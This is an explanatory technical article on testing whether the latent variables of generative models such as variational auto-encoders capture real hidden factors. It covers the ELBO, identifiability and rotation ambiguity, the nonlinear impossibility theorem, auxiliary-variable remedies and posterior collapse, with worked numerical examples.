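# How to test whether a generative model's latent variables capture useful hidden factors

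## What is a latent-variable generative model, and what does it mean for it to fit the data?

A generative model is a probability distribution over data, such as images or sentences, from which a computer can draw new examples. A latent-variable generative model builds that distribution using unobserved variables. For a data set containing only pictures of handwritten digits, these might be a few numbers per picture that represent which digit it is, how thick the pen was and how far the writing leans.

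Some people use these models to generate new images or to estimate how probable a given image is. Others want the latent variables themselves, hoping they capture the properties that really vary across the data. These variables have to be tested separately from the distribution, because a model that reproduces the data almost perfectly can still have latent variables that carry no information, mix several properties together, or are of no use.

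Two classical latent-variable generative models are the Gaussian mixture, whose latent variable is a cluster number, and probabilistic principal component analysis, whose latent variable is a short list of numbers that enters a linear formula. *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) lists both, along with the variational auto-encoder of the early 2010s as a prominent neural example. Variational auto-encoders are still widely used. For example, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes latent diffusion, a method for generating images that first compresses pictures with a variational auto-encoder and then trains a second model on the compressed versions.

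### A model small enough to compute in full

A latent-variable generative model is defined by two distributions. The prior, p(z), gives the probability of each value of the latent variable z before we observe the data point x. The decoder, p(x|z), gives the distribution of x for each value of z. To generate an example, we draw z from the prior and then draw x from the decoder for that z.

Suppose x is a student's score on a test, rescaled so that the average is 0, and the modeller wants z to stand for the ability behind the score. Write N(m, v) for the normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and take

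z ~ N(0, 1)

x given z ~ N(0.8z, 0.36).

In words, the score is 0.8 times the ability plus some luck, and the luck has a standard deviation of 0.6.

Adding up over every possible ability gives the model's overall distribution of scores, the marginal distribution:

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz.

We can find the marginal here without integrating. The score x equals 0.8z + 0.6e, where z and e are independent standard normal variables. A sum of independent normal variables is normal and their variances add, so the marginal distribution of x is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. If real scores also follow the standard normal distribution, the model fits exactly.

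The posterior, p(z|x), runs the other way: it is the distribution of the latent variable once a particular x is known. Bayes' rule gives it as p(x|z) p(z) / p(x). Seen as a function of z, the numerator is proportional to the exponential of

−z²/2 − (x − 0.8z)²/0.72.

The z² terms add up to −z²/(2 × 0.36), as they would for a normal distribution with variance 0.36, and completing the square gives a mean of 0.8x. A student with a score of 1 therefore has a posterior of N(0.8, 0.36). The test has moved the best estimate of the student's ability from 0, give or take 1, to 0.8, give or take 0.6.

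The variance of the luck and the variance of the posterior are both 0.36 only because of the numbers in this example. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) gives the formulas for any number of variables, with a matrix W in place of 0.8 and a noise variance σ². The posterior covariance is σ² times the inverse of M, where M = WᵀW + σ²I. Here M = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so the posterior variance equals σ², the variance of the luck.

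### The variational auto-encoder

If a neural network replaces "0.8z", generation still takes just two draws, but the marginal becomes harder to compute. If z can take only K values, as in a model that sorts sentences into K clusters, the integral becomes a sum of K terms, which a computer can add. With a continuous z and a neural decoder, the integral generally has no exact solution, as *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) explains. Approximating the integral on a grid does not help much either. *Statistical Model Criticism of Variational Auto-Encoders* (Barkhof and Aziz, 2022) uses 10 latent variables for handwritten digits and 32 for English sentences, so a grid with ten points along each variable would need ten billion runs of the decoder for one digit and 10³² for one sentence.

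The posterior is also intractable, because its denominator is p(x). This rules out the classical way to fit these models, the expectation–maximisation algorithm, which needs the posterior in every round.

Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) avoids the problem by adding a second network, the encoder, written q(z|x). The encoder takes a data point and returns an approximation to the posterior, usually a mean and a variance for each latent variable. The same encoder is used for the whole data set, so there is no need to fit a separate approximation for each x. To sample z from the approximate posterior, the computer multiplies random noise by the encoder's standard deviation and adds the encoder's mean. Sampling this way lets gradient-based training adjust the encoder and decoder together.

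Training needs a target that a computer can evaluate, and the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, is that target. Its derivation is short. For every z it is true that p(x) = p(x,z) / p(z|x), so averaging the logarithm of the right-hand side over any distribution of z leaves log p(x) unchanged. Let E stand for the average over values of z drawn from the encoder. Then

log p(x) = E[ log( p(x,z) / p(z|x) ) ]

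and multiplying and dividing by q(z|x) inside the logarithm splits this in two:

log p(x) = E[ log( p(x,z) / q(z|x) ) ] + E[ log( q(z|x) / p(z|x) ) ].

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the encoder's distribution from the true posterior. A Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far one distribution is from another; it is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. So the other term can never exceed log p(x), and that term is the ELBO. Since p(x,z) = p(x|z) p(z), it can also take the form in which people usually compute it:

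ELBO = E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ).

The left part is the reconstruction term, which is high when latent values drawn from the encoder make the original data point probable under the decoder. The right part penalizes the encoder's distribution for moving away from the prior. Neither part contains the intractable p(x).

We can check the bound on the test-score model, where the exact log-likelihood is known. Suppose x = 1 and the encoder returns the exact posterior, N(0.8, 0.36). The squared error (1 − 0.8z)² then averages 0.36, so the reconstruction term is −½ log(2π × 0.36) − 0.36/0.72 = −0.408 − 0.5 = −0.908. The divergence of N(m, v) from N(0, 1) is ½(m² + v − 1 − log v), which is 0.511 here. The bound is therefore −0.908 − 0.511 = −1.419, which equals the exact log-likelihood, the logarithm of the N(0, 1) density at 1.

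If we keep the decoder but use a bad encoder that returns N(0, 1) for every score, the divergence from the prior falls to zero and the reconstruction term drops to −2.686, so the ELBO is also −2.686. The generative model has not changed, so the entire 1.267 drop in the ELBO is the divergence between this encoder's output and the true posterior.

### Measuring the fit

People measure fit on held-out data, which are data points not used in training. The ideal measure is the average of log p(x) over those points, called the held-out log-likelihood. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) shows that the average log p(x) over a data set equals a constant minus the divergence between the distribution of that data and p(x), so a higher value means the two distributions match more closely.

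The easiest stand-in for the log-likelihood to compute is the held-out ELBO, which comes directly from the two networks. The bad encoder above shows its weakness. In that model all the quantities depend on x only through x², which averages 1 when scores follow N(0, 1), so the figures for x = 1 are also the averages over a large held-out sample. An analyst who saw only the ELBOs, −1.419 for one model and −2.686 for the other, might conclude that the second fits the scores worse, even though both fit them perfectly.

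Importance weighting removes most of this error. The analyst draws k values of z from the encoder, computes the weight p(x,z) / q(z|x) for each one, averages the weights and takes the logarithm. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, proved that the expected result equals the ELBO when k = 1, never falls as k grows and never exceeds log p(x). It approaches log p(x) as k goes to infinity if the weights are bounded. In the test-score model, every weight from the exact encoder equals p(1) = 0.242, so a single draw gives the right answer. With the bad encoder, the shortfall is 1.267 for one draw and about 0.005 for 100. The method works less well in larger models, and Kingma and Welling warn that it scales badly to latent spaces with many dimensions.

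Burda and colleagues used 5,000 draws per image to score models of handwritten digits, which were 28-by-28-pixel images in pure black and white. A variational auto-encoder with 50 latent variables reached a negative log-likelihood of 86.76 nats per image (nats are the units given by natural logarithms, and lower scores are better). That is about 0.16 bits per pixel, compared with 1 bit for a model that tosses a fair coin for each pixel. Training the same architecture on the 50-draw bound improved the score to 84.78. Small differences in set-up can matter just as much. When they switched to a fixed method of converting grey pixels to black and white, and trained on 50,000 images instead of 60,000, the variational auto-encoder scored 88.71. Scores from two papers are comparable only if the data were prepared the same way.

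Log-likelihood also has limits as a measure of what people want from a generator. For images, it often depends mostly on fine texture and does not always match human judgements of quality, and in some domains it no longer separates good models from one another (Malkin, 2026, lecture, *Representation learning and evaluation*). Some researchers therefore compare generated samples with real ones using the features of a pretrained network, but this comparison is noisy and misses whatever the features leave out.

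All of these measure p(x), so even a perfect estimate of the log-likelihood would not show whether z has any connection to x. In the test-score example, a decoder that returns N(0, 1) for every z gives the same marginal as before, and so the same likelihood, but the posterior equals the prior for every student. Researchers call this failure posterior collapse.

### Three questions to ask of the model

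Barkhof and Aziz ask separately whether p(x) fits the data, whether inferences about z from the posterior are useful to a practitioner, and whether the encoder and decoder describe the same joint distribution of x and z.

A variational auto-encoder has two joint distributions over x and z. One comes from drawing z from the prior and then x from the decoder. The other comes from picking a real data point x and drawing z from the encoder. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025) stresses that the prior and the decoder completely determine the first distribution, including its posterior. The encoder is added for computation and generally does not match that posterior exactly. *Symmetric Equilibrium Learning of VAEs* (2023) calls an encoder and a decoder consistent if a single joint distribution has both as its conditionals,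 which training on the ELBO does not guarantee.

This matters in practice because people who use such a model almost always read the latent values from the encoder, without seeing the true posterior. The encoder can output the wrong values even when the decoder depends on z as intended.

Checking x and z separately can miss the mismatch. If the two joint distributions agree, their marginals also agree, as *The Information Autoencoding Family* (2018) notes, but matching marginals do not guarantee matching joint distributions. For example, with the bad encoder that returns N(0, 1) for every score, scores and abilities each follow N(0, 1) under both joint distributions. But the correlation between score and ability is 0.8 under the decoder's joint distribution and zero under the encoder's.

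An identity in Kingma and Welling's 2019 introduction connects the questions of fit and agreement. Write q(x) for the distribution of the data and q(x,z) for the encoder's joint distribution. Then

KL( q(x,z) ‖ p(x,z) ) = KL( q(x) ‖ p(x) ) + the average over the data of KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) ).

The left side is the negative average ELBO plus a constant that training cannot change. On the right, the first divergence measures the model's misfit to the data and the second measures the encoder's error. Training on the ELBO reduces their sum, so it can lead to a slightly worse fit if that makes the posterior easier for the encoder to approximate. The equation doesn't account for what z will be used for, so any usefulness is a by-product of training.

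People usually hope that z will be useful because it follows factors of variation, which are real properties that differ from one data point to the next, such as the size of an object in a picture, the topic of a text, or the length of a sentence. But z need not correspond to any real factor. The calculation for the student with a score of 1 never used the fact that z was supposed to be ability, and it would have been the same if the scores really depended on how well the students had slept. We need outside evidence to tell what z represents, especially because the data may not determine the latent variables (the problem of identifiability).

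"Useful" has at least three meanings in this literature. It can mean that the latent variables match factors somebody already knows, for instance because a program drew the pictures and recorded the size of each object. It can mean that people can understand the latent variables, so that someone who watches the output change as one variable moves can say what it controls. It can also mean that the latent variables help with a task. For Malkin, a good representation predicts something people care about, and the usual check is to train a simple classifier on it. A latent variable can be useful in one sense but not another. For example, one that follows the slant of handwritten digits would match a known factor and be easy to understand, but it would be little help in telling a 3 from an 8.

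## Why can two models fit the data equally well and have different hidden factors?

The test-score model belongs to a family of models that all fit equally well. Keep the prior N(0, 1) and let the decoder be

x given z ~ N(az, 1 − a²),

where a is any number between −1 and 1. The marginal variance is a² + (1 − a²) = 1 whatever a is, so every member of the family gives the scores the distribution N(0, 1). The original model has a = 0.8 and the collapsed one has a = 0.

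The value of a does affect how much you can learn about z from a score. The mutual information between the two, a standard measure of this, is −½ log(1 − a²) nats, which is zero for a = 0, 0.511 for a = 0.8 and 1.96 for a = 0.99. Held-out likelihood can't distinguish these models, so using it to choose among them would amount to choosing at random.

The ELBO doesn't reliably identify the better model either. With exact encoders, it equals the log-likelihood, so every model in the family gets the same score. With an imperfect encoder, it wrongly favors the collapsed model, because that model's exact encoder is trivial (it returns N(0, 1) for everybody), while the exact encoder for a = 0.8 takes some learning.

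A second test for each student would remove most of this ambiguity. If luck on the two tests were independent, the scores would have a correlation of a², which is 0.64 under the original model and zero under the collapsed one. The correlation would not determine the sign of a, because −0.8 and 0.8 give the same value. If a is −0.8, a high z means a weak student.

### Rotating the latent variables

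Models can also tie when their latent variables are equally informative. Suppose the two tests are in arithmetic and reading, and that each has its own ability behind it, z₁ and z₂, independent and both N(0, 1):

x₁ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6e₁

x₂ = 0.8z₂ + 0.6e₂.

Now turn the axes by 45 degrees and define w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Each of these has variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so they are again two independent standard normal variables. Solving for z₁ and z₂ and substituting gives

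x₁ = 0.566w₁ − 0.566w₂ + 0.6e₁

x₂ = 0.566w₁ + 0.566w₂ + 0.6e₂.

Each score still has variance 0.32 + 0.32 + 0.36 = 1, and the covariance between the scores is still 0.32 − 0.32 = 0. A model with w as its latent variables therefore has the same prior and exactly the same p(x) as before, but each of its latent variables mixes both abilities in equal parts.

We could interpret w₁ as general ability and w₂ as a leaning towards reading over arithmetic. A psychologist might reasonably prefer either pair of factors, but couldn't use the scores to choose between them because both fit equally well.

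The same thing happens with any number of variables. If W is the matrix of decoder coefficients, the model's covariance for x is WWᵀ + σ²I. Replacing W with WR, where R is a rotation, gives WRRᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ, so nothing observable changes. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, note that this is an old problem in factor analysis, the statistical method that explains many test scores by a few hidden traits. Factor analysts usually pick a rotation by convention. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, give the example of varimax, a rule from 1958 that favours factors with a few large coefficients and many near zero. In the two-test example, varimax would choose z over w, because the squared coefficients of z₁ are 0.64 and 0 while those of w₁ are 0.32 and 0.32. It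 would choose z for its simpler description even if general ability were the real factor.

Linear models avoid this problem if the latent variables are not Gaussian. For example, two independent variables that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, where a point at the far end of one axis must be at the middle of the other, so the rotated variables are not independent. Linear independent component analysis (ICA) uses this dependence to find the right axes. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) shows that if the mixing matrix is square and invertible, there is no noise, and the latent variables are not Gaussian, the data determine the latent variables up to their order, scale, sign and a shift.

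### The impossibility theorem

When the decoder can be any nonlinear function, assuming that the latent variables are independent is not enough to identify them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* for any prior that has a density and makes two or more latent variables independent. For every such prior, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but almost everywhere each output of f depends on every input (∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j).

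The proof constructs f by carrying the prior over to a Gaussian, rotating it there and carrying it back:

1. Replace each latent variable by its cumulative probability, P(zᵢ ≤ v). The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution to each one, which makes them independent standard normal variables.
3. Multiply the list of variables by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. The distribution stays standard normal, but each new variable now depends on all the old ones.
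4. Undo step 2, which gives independent uniform variables again.
5. Undo step 1, which restores the original prior.

For step 3, the proof uses A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a list of d numbers. The first number is √α and each of the others is √((1 − α)/(d − 1)). Any α between 0 and 0.5 gives a valid matrix, which is why the family is infinite.

For example, with a uniform prior on the unit square, step 1 changes nothing. If A is the 45-degree rotation, the point z = (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) after step 2, (0.906, −0.906) after step 3 and (0.818, 0.182) after step 4. Changing only the first latent variable, from 0.9 to 0.6, gives (0.571, 0.429), so both new variables change.

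The rival model uses f(z) as its latent variable, and its decoder first applies the inverse of f. Both models therefore give the same distribution of x. If an algorithm given only x returns variables that match z perfectly, one for one, those variables are completely entangled with respect to f(z). Nothing in the data indicates that z, rather than f(z), is the true set of factors.

Twenty years earlier, *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) had shown that ICA with unrestricted nonlinear functions always has infinitely many solutions. The newer theorem adds an explicit pair of latent spaces in which each variable in one depends on every variable in the other. It covers only priors with independent variables, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for other priors.

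The theorem applies to decoders that can be any function, so it doesn't rule out a particular model recovering the true factors from particular data. To do that, the model needs an inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit equally well, and the true factors have to match that preference. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to pick out the good ones without labels.

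### What breaks the tie

All the known remedies add a condition that the true model meets and the scrambled model fails. One option is to restrict the decoder, and linear ICA does this most strictly by requiring it to be linear. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) cites work that limits the decoder to other special function classes, or makes it sparse, so that each observed variable depends on only a few latent ones.

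The other remedies use more data per example. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) treats many of them as one method, in which the analyst observes an auxiliary variable u alongside each x. The auxiliary variable might be a class label, the time of the observation, or the recent history of a time series. The latent variables must be independent of one another for each fixed value of u, and their distribution must change with u.

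For example, suppose u is the student's school, either A or B. Reading ability has variance 1 in both schools, but arithmetic ability has variance 1 in school A and 4 in school B. The covariance of the rotated variables w₁ and w₂ is (Var(z₂) − Var(z₁))/2, which is 0 in school A and −1.5 in school B. The rotated model requires w₁ and w₂ to be independent within each school, so it can no longer fit both schools, and an analyst with enough scores could reject it.

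Paired data rely on the same principle as the second test, that two measurements of the same object share latent variables but not disturbances. Identifiability proofs exist for this case, even with nonlinear decoders. Another option is to assume sparse mechanisms. For experiments that disable one gene at a time, *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) assumes that each intervention shifts only a few of the cell's latent variables. Rotating the axes would spread each shift over many variables, so a rotated model would look less sparse.

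### One identifiability theorem in detail

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) introduces iVAE, a variational auto-encoder with auxiliary variables u. The data follow x = f(z) + noise, where z consists of n latent variables. For each value of u, the latent variables are independent and each has an exponential family distribution. This means that the log-density of zᵢ is a weighted sum of k fixed functions of zᵢ, with weights that depend on u, plus terms that don't affect the argument. For a normal distribution whose mean and variance both vary with u, k is 2 and the fixed functions are zᵢ and zᵢ².

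The theorem for k ≥ 2 has these assumptions:

- The characteristic function of the noise is zero at most on a set of measure zero. Gaussian noise qualifies.
- The decoder function f never sends two different values of z to the same point, and it has all its second-order cross derivatives.
- The k fixed functions are twice differentiable, and none of them is a linear combination of the others on any region of positive size.
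- There are nk + 1 values of u at which the weights differ in enough directions. Precisely, subtracting the weights at the first value from those at the others must give an invertible nk × nk matrix. Two normal latent variables with changing mean and variance need five such values.

If two models of this kind give the same distribution of x for every u, then each latent variable of one corresponds to exactly one latent variable of the other. The order can differ, and the fixed functions of each matched pair are related by a linear map plus a constant. In the normal case, both z and z² must be linear combinations of z̃, z̃² and a constant, where z̃ is the matching variable in the other model. If z contained any z̃², then z² would contain z̃⁴, which is not allowed. So z is z̃ rescaled and shifted, and only the order, scale, sign and shift remain unknown. When there is noise, a single x does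 not determine z exactly, so the theorem recovers the posterior up to those changes.

The rotation problem returns if the latent variables are normal and only their means depend on u. Rotating two independent normal variables with equal, constant variance leaves them independent at every u, with their means rotated in the same way. In the school example, we couldn't choose between z and w if schools differed in average ability but not in spread.

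In simulations built to meet the assumptions, Khemakhem and colleagues divided time series into 40 segments of 1,000 points and used the segment as u. After matching each of the iVAE's latent variables to a true one, they found an average correlation above 0.95. An ordinary variational auto-encoder and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the true variables. Khemakhem and colleagues later withdrew their claim that the theorem extends to discrete data, after finding an error in the proof.

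Their guarantee for the trained model also requires infinite data, an encoder flexible enough to match the true posterior, and training that reaches the best possible ELBO. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that the founding papers on auxiliary variables give no guidance on how much data is enough.

### When the assumptions only roughly hold

Neither real data nor a trained model's fit ever meets such conditions exactly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves, for the class of models it studies, that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the maximum likelihood and still have entirely dissimilar representations. It also reports networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, that perform similarly but represent the images differently. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*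 (2025) describes a similar problem with the decoder. If the class of allowed functions is loosened slightly, an identifiability theorem may no longer hold, and the difference would be hard to detect from the data.

*Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from theorems that split each observation into three blocks and require the blocks to be independent given the latent variable z. It examines what can still be proved when the blocks are dependent. In a chest X-ray, for example, z might be the state of a patient's lung cancer. How deeply the patient breathed in affects many regions of the image at once, so those regions stay dependent even for a fixed z. The paper measures the size of this violation. Below a threshold, the learned variables are still an invertible function of the true ones, unaffected by the patient's breathing.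 Above it, Li and colleagues prove only that the error is at most proportional to the violation.

But an invertible function of z can still be a rotation. To separate the individual variables, Li and colleagues also need independent latent variables and a sparsity condition, and they leave the approximate version of this step to future work. The threshold and the bound also depend on the true distribution of x given z, so a practitioner could not compute them from the data alone.

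Cui and Xu prove a more encouraging result for a simpler kind of decoder. Their x is a list of p yes-or-no answers, such as responses to an exam, and the probability of each "yes" is a known function of a weighted sum of the latent variables. The model has to learn both the weights and the distribution of the latent variables. For almost every setting of the weights, slightly different weights with a suitably altered latent distribution give exactly the same distribution of answers. But as p grows, the largest possible difference between the weights shrinks at least as fast as exp(−c(log p)²) for some positive constant c, which is faster than any power of 1/p. With enough questions, the data therefore nearly determine the weights up to rotation. The choice of axes remains undetermined even in the limit, because this measure of difference ignores rotations.

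Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, applied the auxiliary-variable approach to a pretrained video model. They kept the model fixed and trained a small network on its internal representation, using time and control signals as u. On simulated physical and robotic systems, they recovered blocks of the true state variables almost perfectly. They caution that if the assumptions hold only approximately, the method may find mixtures or blocks of factors instead of single ones.

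### Do real models prefer the right axes anyway?

One objection to the rotation argument is that variational auto-encoders trained without labels often produce latent variables that each follow one factor, so something in them must favour the right axes.

*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) confirms that with a rotationally symmetric prior, rotating the latent space changes neither the likelihood nor the ELBO, provided the encoder's distribution can rotate too. Ordinary encoders don't allow this because, to make the computation easier, they give each latent variable its own variance and leave out correlations, so rotation can change their ELBO.

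Their example uses a decoder that turns two latent variables into three outputs: 4z₁ + z₂, −3z₁ + z₂ and 5z₁ − z₂. The encoder adds noise to the latent variables, with variances s₁ and s₂, which adds 50s₁ + 3s₂ to the expected squared error. The divergence term in the ELBO penalizes small variances, and in the simplified problem it holds the product s₁s₂ fixed. If the product is 1, the smallest added error is 24.5, reached by putting most of the noise on z₂, which affects the output less. After a 45-degree rotation, the two latent variables affect the output about equally, the added error becomes 30.5s₁ + 22.5s₂, and its minimum is 52.4. Training therefore favours the unrotated axes over the rotated ones. In general, it favours axes whose effects on the output are at right angles and as unequal as possible, much like the axes found by principal component analysis (PCA), which are the directions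 in which data vary most.

To check the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues gave the encoder a full covariance matrix, which removes the preference. On dSprites, a set of computer-drawn shapes with known factors, the disentanglement score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain auto-encoder without noise.

The bias does exist, as the objection says, but whether it picks the right axes depends on the data. In the two-test model it has no effect, because arithmetic and reading ability influence the scores equally and the noise worsens the fit equally in every rotation. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, showed that the match between the axes the bias picks and the true factors is fragile on standard test images. They trained the same model many times and kept the runs with the most and the least disentangled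 latent variables. They then trained a network to make small changes to the images that would suit the least disentangled run better, while leaving every factor, such as an object's size or colour, as it was.

On Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes, the targeted changes lowered the disentanglement score of a β-VAE (a variational auto-encoder with extra weight on the divergence term) from 0.60 to 0.09. With random noise of the same size instead, the score was 0.66. A method that uses time structure and is not a variational auto-encoder scored 0.44 before the targeted changes and 0.47 after. The results on dSprites are less clear, since random noise alone lowered the β-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.14, while the targeted changes lowered it to 0.07.

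The same experiment gives reason for caution about identifiability theorems. Slow-VAE is a variational auto-encoder with a proof of identifiability based on time structure, yet its score fell from 0.53 to 0.13 on the altered Shapes3D images. Zietlow and colleagues conclude that it too had succeeded because of the convenient structure of the data. They leave open whether natural data have that structure, which anyone relying on the bias would need to know.

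### Likelihood, samples and usefulness

Even apart from latent variables, a good fit is a poor guide to what a model is useful for. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed that when the data have many dimensions, a model's likelihood, the look of its samples and its usefulness in an application can be almost independent of each other.

Take a model p with an excellent likelihood and a model q that produces only white noise, and mix them:

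0.01p(x) + 0.99q(x).

Suppose a mixture draws 1% of its samples from a model p and 99% from noise. Its density is never less than 0.01p(x), so its log-likelihood is at most log 100 = 4.61 nats per image below that of p. For CIFAR-10 pictures, the gap between two models can be thousands of nats, so nobody would notice this loss. On Burda and colleagues' small black-and-white digits, though, a better training method gained about 2 nats, so the loss would stand out.

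A model can also produce perfect-looking samples and have a terrible likelihood on new images, for example by storing the training images and adding imperceptible noise to them. If this model replaces q in the mixture, 99% of the samples look real, and the log-likelihood still drops by at most 4.61 nats.

Poor samples need not make a model useless either. Suppose p and q each also predict a label y from x, and we use the noisy mixture to classify a real image. Bayes' rule gives the prediction from p a weight of

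1 / (1 + 99q(x)/p(x)).

If the image is e¹⁰ times as probable under p as under q, this weight is 0.996, and for real images the ratio is usually far larger. The mixture therefore classifies almost exactly as p does, even though nearly everything it generates is noise. Theis and colleagues recommend testing a model directly on the task it is meant for.

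## Does the model use its latent variables at all?

Trained networks often end up like the collapsed test-score model, which fits the data well but has a latent variable that carries no information about the data. Checking for posterior collapse comes before asking what the latent variables mean, because a variable that carries no information can't represent any factor of variation.

An early and severe case of unused latent variables occurred in a language model. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) wanted the latent variables to represent the whole sentence, perhaps including its topic or style. The encoder and decoder were both LSTMs, networks that process a sequence one word at a time. In nearly every training run, the encoder's output became equal to the prior for every sentence, leaving an ordinary language model.

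This happened partly because the decoder was so strong. It predicts each word from z and all the previous words, which are so informative that a good LSTM can represent any distribution over sentences without z. Earlier variational auto-encoders for images had much weaker decoders, which treated the pixels as independent given z. Such a decoder can't make the left half of a 3 match the right half unless z carries information about the digit. Bowman and colleagues add that an LSTM is sensitive to noise in its internal state, and sampling z adds noise. The decoder therefore learns early in training to predict without z, and the encoder then gets almost no signal to improve.

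They used two remedies together. KL annealing multiplies the divergence term by a weight that rises from zero to 1, so that storing information in z adds little to the loss at first. Word dropout hides some of the earlier words from the decoder during training. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, an ordinary language model had a negative log-likelihood of 100 (lower is better). The variational auto-encoder with both remedies scored 101, of which the divergence from the prior made up only 2. The latent variables helped a lot only when all the earlier words were hidden from both models. The language model then scored 135 and the variational auto-encoder 125, with a divergence of 15.

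### Rate and distortion

Reversing the signs of the ELBO's two terms and averaging them over the data gives two costs, the distortion D and the rate R:

−ELBO = D + R

D = average of −log p(x|z)

R = average of KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ).

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, use these two costs to bracket the mutual information I between the data and the encoder's latent values:

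H − D ≤ I ≤ R.

Here H is the entropy of the data, a constant that no model can change. To derive the bounds, take averages over pairs in which x comes from the data and z from the encoder. Let q(z) be the aggregated posterior, the distribution of latent values that results from running the encoder over the whole data set. The information is the average of log( q(z|x) / q(z) ). The rate has the prior in place of q(z), so

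R = I + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ),

and R can't be smaller than I because a divergence is never negative.

To get the lower bound, we can write the same information as the average of log( q(x|z) / q(x) ), where q(x|z) is the distribution of data points that the encoder maps to a given z. Replacing q(x|z) with the decoder p(x|z) cannot raise this average, again because the difference is a divergence. The result is the average of log p(x|z) minus the average of log q(x), which is H − D.

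In the test-score model, H is the entropy of N(0, 1), which is 1.419 nats. The model with a useful latent variable has R = 0.511 and D = 0.908. H − D is also 0.511, so the two bounds are equal and the information is exactly 0.511 nats. The model with an empty latent variable has R = 0 and D = 1.419. R + D is 1.419 for both models, so their ELBOs are equal, but their rates differ.

The bounds also explain why a powerful decoder encourages collapse. They imply that R + D is never less than H. If a decoder can reach D = H without using z, R + D is already at its minimum. Storing a nat of information in z would then add at least one nat to the rate and remove at most one nat from the distortion, so any imperfection in the encoder would increase the total.

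### Equal scores and unequal latent variables

Alemi and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. Each observation was the result of a hidden coin flip, with a 70% chance of heads, blurred by noise and sorted into one of 30 bins. The observation and the coin shared 0.5 nats of information. A model trained on the ELBO matched the data distribution but had a rate of 0.0002 nats. They then trained the same model to minimize D + |0.5 − R|, which penalizes any departure from a target rate of 0.5 nats. This model matched the data equally well, had a rate of 0.4999 nats, and sorted its latent values into two clusters holding about 70% and 30% of the probability. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results. However, they knew the correct target in advance, which nobody would with real data.

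On MNIST, the standard handwritten digits in black and white, they combined two encoders, two decoders and three priors into 12 architectures and trained 209 models. They multiplied the rate in the objective by a weight β between 0.1 and 10. The lowest total, 80.2 nats, came from a model with a rate of zero. One architecture, with a simple encoder, a powerful decoder and a flexible prior, shows the full range:

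| β | Rate R | Distortion D | R + D | What a reconstructed digit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | nothing (an 8 came back as a 3) |
| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | the digit and the width of the strokes |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | the digit and its style |
| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | almost every pixel |

The top two models differ by only 0.3 nats in their totals, and both generate good-looking digits, but in one of them z has no connection to the picture. The descriptions in the last column come from looking at samples, so they are less reliable than the numbers. When all 12 architectures used the ordinary weight of β = 1, at most one ended up like the model in the second row.

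Alemi and colleagues found the same pattern on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. Fourteen models had similar totals of rate plus distortion, between 90.4 and 91.2 nats, but their rates ranged from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats. They therefore urge researchers to report rate and distortion separately.

### What causes the collapse

Many papers attributed collapse to the divergence term of the ELBO, which rewards an encoder for staying near the prior. Lucas and colleagues showed that this term can't be the only cause, because collapse also happens when the likelihood is exact and no encoder is involved.

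The test-score model shows how a fixed decoder variance can leave z unused. Let the decoder be x given z ~ N(wz, σ²), fix σ² at 1, as many public implementations do, and train only w. The model's variance for the scores is w² + 1, while the real variance is 1, so the best value of w is zero and z carries no information about x. With σ² fixed at 0.36, the best w is 0.8 (or −0.8). For linear models, Lucas and colleagues proved that an unused latent variable can start to follow a direction in the data only if the variance along that direction is larger than σ². They also proved that the ELBO adds no local maxima to those the likelihood already has. If σ² is trained too, training no longer gets stuck at the collapsed solutions of the linear model.

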